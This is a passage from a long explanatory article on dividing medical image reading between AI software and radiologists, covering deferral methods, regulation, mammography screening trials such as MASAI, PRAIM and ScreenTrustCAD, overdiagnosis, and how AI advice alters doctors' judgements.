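| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
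| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Human readings fell from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. Dvijotham and Cemgil's announcement leads with a 25% cut in false positives with no loss of true positives, which is the goal of the setting for specificity. But on these figures the setting for sensitivity finds about 11 more cancers and produces about 460 more false alarms, or 41 for each cancer. Anyone with an R of 83 should prefer it. The statistical tests are also lenient, because a result up to five percentage points worse still counts as "non-inferior". In this group, five points is about 21 cancers or 1,270 false alarms.

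CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial programs that screen for tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring to the radiologists gained nothing, and even a version fitted directly to the test answers barely improved on them. Splitting cases helps only when the doctor and the machine are each better at some of them. For liver scarring on CT, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the software was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing those cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist by 74–92%.

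Dvijotham and Cemgil call their work theoretical because it replays historical records. The radiologists in the UK records read every mammogram, and nearly all were normal. If they received only the mammograms that software could not classify confidently, they would see a higher share of cancers and might well recall patients more readily.

### Real doctors and tired doctors

Most research on learning to defer simulates doctors by adding errors to the correct answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. The standard method, which chooses between the two for each case, was no more accurate than the AI alone, at 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also send a case to a radiologist who could see the AI's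 output. With this third option, the system passed 38% of decisions to a human.

That is a large gain, but the dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool up to ten radiologists into one average reader. A router whose only input was which of 14 conditions was in question did as well as any other. It had apparently learned whether the radiologist or the machine is better at each condition, rather than which images are hard. Each decision also covers only one condition on one X-ray, so a radiologist might still have to open most of the X-rays.

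Doctors' accuracy also varies during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, the clearing threshold at R = 83 would rise from 0.27% to 0.44% over the morning. Mou and colleagues adjust the routing to the doctor's recent accuracy. In screening, though, nobody knows whether a recall was right until the follow-up tests are done, and a wrong all-clear may take years to emerge, but they do test their method with late and missing feedback. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use the number of cases the doctor has already read, which a hospital knows at once. They assume that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines,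 and they keep the doctor's share of cases within set limits. Both methods did better than fixed routing in tests with simulated doctors.

### What regulators allow

In the US, the FDA authorises each program for a stated use. The law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, which covers guidance from 2026. A program that reads images therefore counts as a medical device whether or not a doctor checks it. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, according to IntuitionLabs. Aidoc's First Read has an FDA "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale. The company says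 clinicians will keep final approval of the program's reports.

Europe has gone further in radiology. In 2022, Oxipit obtained EU clearance for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, as The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports. ChestLink issues reports only on X-rays it classes as healthy. In September 2026, Vara obtained certification for software that reports normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Both products handle low-risk cases, where the cost calculation most strongly supports leaving out the doctor.

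Certification lets a company sell a product for that use, but it does not change the rules of a screening programme that requires two doctors. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. Oversight could mean monitoring the system's results without a doctor reading every image. Manufacturers often offer narrower versions of their products in the US than elsewhere, according to a petition described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

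### Should the doctor get the hard cases?

In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported that its system MAI-DxO outperformed generalist physicians by a wider margin on hard cases than on typical ones. The cases were simulated, and both the system and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results make it less obvious that the machine should take the easy cases and the doctor the hard ones, as plans for case allocation usually propose.

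The study tested diagnosis, which is a different task from screening images for a handful of cancers among a thousand mostly healthy people, and the physicians were not specialists in reading images. The result therefore gives no estimate of how many cancers a program would miss among the mammograms it clears. It is still evidence against assigning cases by difficulty alone. Under the cost rule, a hard case goes to the doctor only if the doctor is better at it by enough to justify the time.

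### Errors on the cases nobody reads

If software clears a mammogram by itself and misses a cancer, no doctor is there to catch the mistake, and the cancer may be found only when the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screen. A doctor reading alone also misses cancers, but different doctors make different mistakes, while a fault in the software, for instance after a change of scanner, can cause the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

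Defenders of splitting reply that doctors can re-read a sample of the cleared images. This works, but it takes more reading than it may seem. Suppose software clears 100,000 people a year, about 30 of whom (0.03%) have cancer. If doctors re-read a random 2% and find 80% of the cancers in them, they will find about one every two years. If a fault then quadruples the number of missed cancers, the same audit will find about two a year, which could easily be chance. Re-reading 20% would reveal the fault clearly, because doctors would find about 19 cancers a year instead of five, but they would then be doing a fifth of the reading that the software had saved them.

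Screening programmes can also count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one is due. The count covers everyone the software cleared and needs no extra reading, but completing it takes as long as the gap between screens, which is three years in England.

A targeted audit may be quicker than a random one. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) uses data from a chest X-ray program in routine use to predict which of its results a radiologist would dispute, so that those can get a second reading. Radiologists disagreed with the program 6.5% of the time on average, so they would accept most results in a random sample. The study concludes that the approach could balance risk against workload if the predictor raised fewer false alarms. A predictor trained on past disagreements may miss a new kind of fault, so some random re-reading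 is still necessary.

Once an audit finds a problem, the hospital can adjust the split without replacing the software. When Dvijotham and colleagues tried one of their mammography programs on US patients from a population it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell. They re-tuned only CoDoC, which then sent the doctor more of the cases where the program had become less reliable than the doctor. With as few as 40 local cases for tuning, the combination did better than either the program or the doctors alone.

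## What screening studies have found

Most of the evidence for splitting cases between doctor and machine comes from reanalysing old records. The main exception is breast screening, where researchers in Sweden and Germany have since 2021 compared ways of dividing the work in studies of more than 600,000 women attending for a mammogram. Prompting software was also used longest in routine breast screening, with poor results.

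### Early prompting software in US clinics

The prompting programs that entered US clinics from 1998 had done well in tests on selected mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for such software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Two large studies, published in 2007 and 2015, examined the software's effects in ordinary clinics, using records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links US mammography data to cancer registries.

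The 2007 study covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the software during that time. Their recall rate then rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their biopsy rate rose by 20%, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found. Only someone with an R above about 156 would accept that, which is nearly twice the break-even figure of 83 in the earlier worked example. The area under the ROC curve was also lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919), so a lower threshold doesn't fully explain the results.

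By 2015 the software had improved and mammograms were digital, so the second study was a fairer test. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with software between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software (83.3% against 89.6%), but that comparison is less reliable because they may have used the software for harder mammograms. Neither study assigned the software at random.

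False marks explain much of the disappointment. Even if the software raised sensitivity by a fifth, which is optimistic, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial used newer software, and also used it to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that the software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

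Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious spots, but only after reading the unmarked images. Their instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. A radiologist looked at every mammogram and made every decision to recall.

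The software's scale puts roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. Lång's team used a second reader only for mammograms scoring 10, where earlier studies had found 87–90% of the cancers that screening detects. The team therefore based the cut-off on where the cancers were and how much reading it would save, not on a stated value of R.

Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 244 cancers from 861 recalls, while standard reading found 203 from 817. AI support therefore found 41 more cancers with only three more false alarms. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI-supported group and 83,231 in the standard group, a reduction of 44%. The difference in cancers found was of borderline statistical significance at that stage, but it grew to 29% more cancers with AI support in the full trial.

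The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The rates below come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the counts come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
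| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as *non-inferior* if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion.

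The trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The title of the ASCO Post's article, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, therefore overstates the result. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

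Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin with the saved reading time in mind, so it reflects a judgement about how many extra interval cancers that saving would justify. At the control group's rate, 20% is 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the procedure saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women. They would therefore have accepted up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, which is about 52 hours of a radiologist's work at their assumed rate of 50 readings an hour. The result was much better than this limit, which some people would call too lenient.

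More than half of the 6.7-point gain in sensitivity comes from extra cancers diagnosed in the AI group. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, nobody would have noticed the other 65 within two years. They raise the AI group's sensitivity, but similar cancers in the control group were not diagnosed, so its sensitivity leaves them out. If both groups had 355 cancers, with 82 of them missed in the AI group, its sensitivity would be 76.9% and the gain would be 3.1 points.

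### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, in which radiologists chose whether to use AI software. Two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, at least one of them used a viewer made by Vara, the company that later obtained certification for reporting normal exams without a radiologist.

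The viewer tagged mammograms with very low scores as "normal" and had a "safety net" for those with very high scores. The radiologist read first, and if they judged a very high-scoring mammogram "unsuspicious", an alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. This is second reading with very few prompts, as the alert appeared for only 2,233 of 260,739 women. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers being found, or fewer than two false alarms per cancer. Given that yield, some of the 1,156 rejected alerts probably concerned cancers too, and follow-up should show how many.

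The study team, which included Vara staff, had used earlier German screening data to set the study's thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. As in MASAI, the targets were shares of the workload.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls fell slightly, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. On these figures, missed cancers and false alarms both became rarer, so there was no trade-off between them.

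But the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function. The team discovered this during the study and had to change its analysis plan. In the unadjusted data, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 against 6.0, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4, or about 12 more false alarms for each extra cancer. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with simulations and a placebo analysis, and it held up. Even 12 false alarms per extra cancer would be worthwhile at R = 83. Still, the claim that AI found more cancers with no more recalls depends here on a model rather than on random assignment, as in MASAI.

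*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from Denmark, where cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after the national programme brought in AI. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a study at a Stockholm hospital in which two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit each independently read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. This design let the researchers work out what would have happened with any combination of first readers.

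| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,447 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI found 11 more cancers and caused 84 fewer false alarms, so it was better at any R. The choice between AI alone and two radiologists depends on R. AI alone found four fewer cancers but caused 764 fewer false alarms, or 191 fewer for each additional cancer missed. On these counts, anyone with an R below 191 would prefer AI alone to two radiologists. These counts are uncertain, though. The confidence interval for AI alone runs from 7% fewer cancers found to 4% more, and at 7% fewer, AI alone would avoid about 44 false alarms for each additional cancer missed.

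AI together with one radiologist found 15 more cancers than AI alone, with 45 more false alarms for each extra cancer. The radiologist also did about 3,700 readings per extra cancer. If a reading counts as a hundredth of a false alarm, as in the earlier deferral example, the total is equivalent to about 82 false alarms per extra cancer. Someone with an R of 83 would be almost indifferent between adding the radiologist and using AI alone.

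Dembrower's team chose the threshold themselves before the study began. They used old mammograms to look for the score at which one radiologist plus AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The actual gain was 4%, and they conclude that hospitals may have to recalibrate during use. This is the only one of the three studies whose target was a number of cancers, but like the other two, it did not specify how many extra false alarms would be acceptable for each additional cancer found.

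"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name, because radiologists still reviewed everything the software flagged. The software flagged 1,898 women whom both radiologists had passed as normal. After discussion, the reviewers recalled only 87 of them, 19 of whom had cancer. Knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing may have made the reviewers too ready to dismiss a flag, so the study could understate what the software can find. Since the same women had all three readings, the study cannot compare interval cancers between the arrangements.

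### Mammograms that the software calls normal

At least one radiologist checked every woman's images in these studies, but the results give some idea of what would happen if software cleared some women on its own. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 women.

In PRAIM, which has more data, Vara's software tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal across both groups. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women anyway and found 45 cancers, so each cancer found took about 11,600 readings and came with 67 false alarms. At R = 83, reading these mammograms is worthwhile only if one false alarm is worse than the time spent on more than 700 readings; at R = 200, the figure is about 90. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the AI group would still have found 16.7%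 more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

Among the tagged women, radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 in the control group but only 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and women were not randomly assigned to the groups, but radiologists may also have searched less carefully once they saw the tag. If so, the AI group's figures make clearing these women look safer than it is. Based on the control group alone, having radiologists continue to read these women's images would produce 45 false alarms for each cancer found.

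A Norwegian study of stored 3D mammograms from 30,724 examinations looked at a milder option, in which a radiologist does a second reading only for high-risk cases. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this option could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

### EDITH and the choice of threshold in the UK

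The next large source of evidence will be England's EDITH trial, which tests software in place of one of the two readers. It launched on 23 November 2026 with £10 million in funding and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Citizen's report of the same name (2026) says the trial has 30 sites. EDITH is more than six times the size of MASAI, and England's three-year gap between screens leaves more time for interval cancers to appear, so it has a better chance of showing whether their number changes. Because of that gap, if recruitment takes the full three years, interval cancers cannot be counted for every participant before late 2032.

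In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. A simple calculation supports this warning. At 50 readings an hour, dropping one reading for each of 700,000 women would save 14,000 hours, or about seven years of one radiologist's work, spread over three years and 30 sites.

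*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an earlier UK study, tested the software on stored mammograms from 50,000 women at two English centres. Before the test, the developer used 10,000 other cases from each centre to pick the threshold that best suited the local recall rate. The developer said it would do the same before any clinical use in the national programme. This is sensible and avoids a sudden jump in recalls, but it also builds each centre's existing balance of missed cases and false alarms into the software, even if no one chose that balance deliberately.

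### Overdiagnosis

Some of the extra cancers found would never have caused trouble in the patient's lifetime. Finding such a cancer is called *overdiagnosis*, and the calculations so far have wrongly counted it as a benefit. The woman may have surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need, which is far worse than a false alarm, yet she still counts as a success in the screening statistics.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and, in some women, never would. DCIS often shows up as specks of calcium, which software is good at detecting. At the seven US facilities that adopted the early programs, detection of DCIS rose by 34% and detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%, though neither change was statistically significant. The 2015 study also found more DCIS with software, but no increase in invasive cancer.

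Newer software shows some of the same pattern. In MASAI's interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ. In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was within the range of chance. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found only four fewer cancers than two radiologists but eight fewer invasive ones. It avoided 191 false alarms for each additional cancer missed, or 96 for each additional invasive cancer missed.

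An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In the full MASAI trial, most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel interprets as a sign of real benefit. This is evidence against the idea that the software mostly finds DCIS. But an invasive cancer that grows too slowly ever to cause harm would also be small and would not have spread, so these features cannot show whether finding the additional cancers benefits patients.

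The 65 extra diagnoses in MASAI's AI group are a mixture of cancers found early and cancers that would never have surfaced, in unknown proportions. Let q be the share of extra cancers that are overdiagnosed, and k the number of false alarms judged as bad as one overdiagnosis. If false alarms hardly change, as in MASAI, finding the extra cancers is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × R > q × k.

If half of the extra cancers detected are overdiagnosed, detecting them is worthwhile only for someone who thinks that missing a cancer that matters is worse than treating one that doesn't. Most people probably think so. If four in five are overdiagnosed, a miss has to be more than four times as bad as an overdiagnosis, which is much less obvious. So R alone is not enough to choose a threshold, since two people with the same R may disagree about k.

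Later screening rounds could help to estimate q. If the software mostly found cancers early, the control group should catch up at its next screens. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI. If women from the control group have AI-supported reading next time, the software will find their harmless cancers too, and the control group will catch up whether the extra cancers were harmless or just found early.

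### Would the results hold in the US?

The main saving in the European studies comes from dropping a second reading, but in the US one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A US clinic that copied MASAI's rule would add a second reader only for the roughly 7% of women with a score of 10, so its reading would increase by about 7%. To reduce the work, it would have to let software clear some women without a radiologist reading their mammograms.

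US clinics also need a different comparison, between one radiologist with AI and one without. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader alone. So if AI-supported reading does better than two radiologists, it should beat one by a wider margin, provided the radiologists behave the same way.

The Swedish results may not carry over to the US, because radiologists' thresholds for recall are so different. US radiologists in the 2015 study recalled about 9% of women, while those in MASAI's control group recalled 2%. When radiologists already recall so many women, there are fewer missed cancers for software to find and more false alarms to prevent, so a program that reduces recalls might be more useful in the US. US clinics also lack the discussion between two radiologists that reduced 1,898 flags to 87 recalls in Stockholm.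 Without it, many more of the software's false flags could lead to recalls, as happened with the early prompting programs.

The MASAI trial used one make of mammography machine, one program and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre, so its results may not apply to other settings, in the US or elsewhere. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told Telegraph India that the results would be hard to reproduce in India, where there is no organised national screening and image quality varies greatly between hospitals.

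## How machine advice changes doctors' errors

The early US programs and the Swedish trials gave very different results, perhaps partly because radiologists responded differently to what the software showed them. Screening studies can't separate that response from other differences between clinics, but experiments can isolate it by giving the same doctor the same image with and without advice. The response also matters for choosing a threshold, because the best setting for the software alone may not be the best for the doctor and software together.

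### The operating point of the pair

Suppose a reader finds 75% of cancers unaided, the software marks 80% of the rest, and the reader accepts half of those marks. With second reading, the reader and software together find 75% + (25% × 80% × 50%) = 85% of cancers. The hospital then lowers the software's threshold so that it marks 90% of the cancers the reader missed. This also produces more false marks, so the reader becomes more sceptical and accepts only 40% of the correct ones. Together they now find 75% + (25% × 90% × 40%) = 84%.

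The software detects more cancers than before, but the reader and software together detect fewer. The change would increase their joint detections only if the reader accepted more than 44% of the correct marks. If the pair also raises more false alarms at the new setting, that setting is worse for them at any R, even if it would be better for software working alone.

The designer can still use Metz's slope rule to find the best operating point, but has to apply it to the ROC curve of the doctor and software working together. The software's own curve doesn't show whether doctors will accept its advice, so the designer has to test doctors using the software at several thresholds.

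When the marks are on the screen from the start, the reader's own search may change too. Let q be the share of all cancers that the software marks, s₁ the share of marked cancers that the reader reports, and s₀ the share of unmarked cancers that the reader reports. The pair's sensitivity is

q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀.

If the machine marks 80% of cancers (q), and the reader finds 95% of the marked cancers (s₁) and 50% of the unmarked ones (s₀), the pair finds 86% of all cancers. If the reader comes to rely on the marks and s₀ drops to 30%, the pair finds 82%.

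### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why doctors gain so little from good advice. Rajpurkar, who argues for giving doctors and machines separate roles, co-wrote it. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's probabilities, or with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

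The team used three designs because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition. No radiologist saw a patient twice, so this design can compare averages but cannot show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changes.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the AI's earlier output.
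- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. They could not have remembered AI output they had not yet seen, but a second look might itself have changed their opinion.

Accuracy was measured as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a biopsy, but the results held under several other definitions of accuracy. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

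The AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' assessments would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but it did not make radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them by about 4%. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between their estimates and the experts' verdict by 4%.

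Large effects in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Radiologists performed better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

### Two mistakes in using the advice

More information should never make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, so these radiologists must have been combining it incorrectly. To find out how, Agarwal's team fitted a model in which a radiologist's final odds of disease are

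(strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (the radiologist's own odds)^d.

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner calculates that strength given what they have already seen in the image, and gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1). The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading, an error called automation neglect. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

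Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. For one patient, a radiologist puts the probability at 20%, and the AI shows 30%. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the right answer would be about 49%, but the fitted model predicts that the radiologist will say about 30%. However, the AI may be reacting to the same faint shadow that led the radiologist to say 20%. If a real abnormality that looks like this usually gets a much higher score, then 30% is evidence *against* disease, and the radiologist should go below 20%.

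Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but this error alone does no harm. The radiologist's judgment still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any decision that changes should improve. But treating overlapping evidence as independent can move the judgment too far or in the wrong direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that even informative advice can lead people who make this mistake to worse decisions.

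The data fit this explanation. In about 25% of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would still adjust in the right direction without overshooting. In these cases, the AI reduced the average gap from the experts' verdict by 9.5 percentage points. In 22.5%, such a radiologist would adjust in the wrong direction, and the gap grew by 4.2 points. In the remaining 52%, the adjustment would be in the right direction but could be too large, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the three effects almost cancel out.

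About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. According to follow-up work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit, but radiologists who judge their own accuracy realistically gain more.

### Why an assisted doctor is rarely the best choice

Agarwal's team then calculated whether each case should be decided by the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. When the AI gave a low probability, assisted radiologists did better than unassisted ones, but the AI alone did better than both and took none of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its output made them worse.

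For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed case costs society less than $100. If a missed case costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists who see the AI's output, so better training could change the conclusion. These radiologists saw 50 worked examples of the AI's output before they began but had no long experience with it.

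The calculation depends on R, the number of times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The study estimates R by comparing the probabilities radiologists stated with the follow-up they recommended. The median estimate was 2, which puts the threshold for follow-up at a probability of one in three. This R is far below the 83 in the earlier mammography example, but follow-up for a common finding on a chest X-ray is a different decision, and the participants knew that the patients were past cases. The estimate would also be too low if radiologists overstated the probabilities. A hospital with a much higher R could need a different division of cases.

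The study's AI, CheXpert, also dates from 2019, and a more accurate program would probably decide more cases alone. The study considers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for one finding will look for others.

### Choosing a design without testing them all

A hospital could show doctors exact probabilities, coloured warnings or nothing, and could automate any range of cases, but it can't run a trial of every combination. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose measuring a single curve instead. They tested the method with online participants who fact-checked statements, so their results are not evidence about doctors.

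The curve V(x) is the share of cases people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability of x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide the cases it rates at 95% if people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, while people should decide the cases rated at 60% if they get 75% of them right. The shape of the curve also determines how much to reveal, since the exact figures are worth showing if people do better on average when they see 60% for some cases and 80% for others than when they see 70% for all of them.

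In the first stage, the researchers estimated the curve and used it to predict the accuracy of five designs. In the second, they tested all five, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability made no detectable difference. When people had to decide every case, showing the AI's assessment clearly helped, but three levels of warning worked about as well as exact figures.

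Like the radiologists, the participants gave the AI's advice too little weight, but apparently for a different reason. They responded about correctly to the AI but were overconfident in their own judgement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with qualitative AI recommendations, finds signs of both causes, since people give the AI more weight when they think it accurate and less when they are confident in their own view. Evidence of the AI's accuracy helps people who doubt it, but people who overrate themselves need feedback on their own errors.

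Using the method in screening would take more work. The fact-checking experiment maximised accuracy, which sets R at 1. The method allows for other goals, but at R = 83 the important part of the curve is around a risk of 1%, where only about 100 in 10,000 patients have cancer. The method also assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever cases they receive, but radiologists who know that the software has removed the easy cases may respond differently.

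### When the software withholds its advice

If uncertain advice does harm, the software could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Studies of this approach, called *selective prediction*, usually assume that when the software gives no advice, doctors decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 US clinicians who treat patients in hospital.

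Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. They worked on the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of the AI's predictions or only the more reliable ones. Clinicians in the second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the other predictions, and before starting they had to confirm they understood that this message was not an opinion about the patient.

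The results below cover only the 28 predictions that the system could withhold, which were right about 10% of the time.

| | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed cases (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False alarms (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

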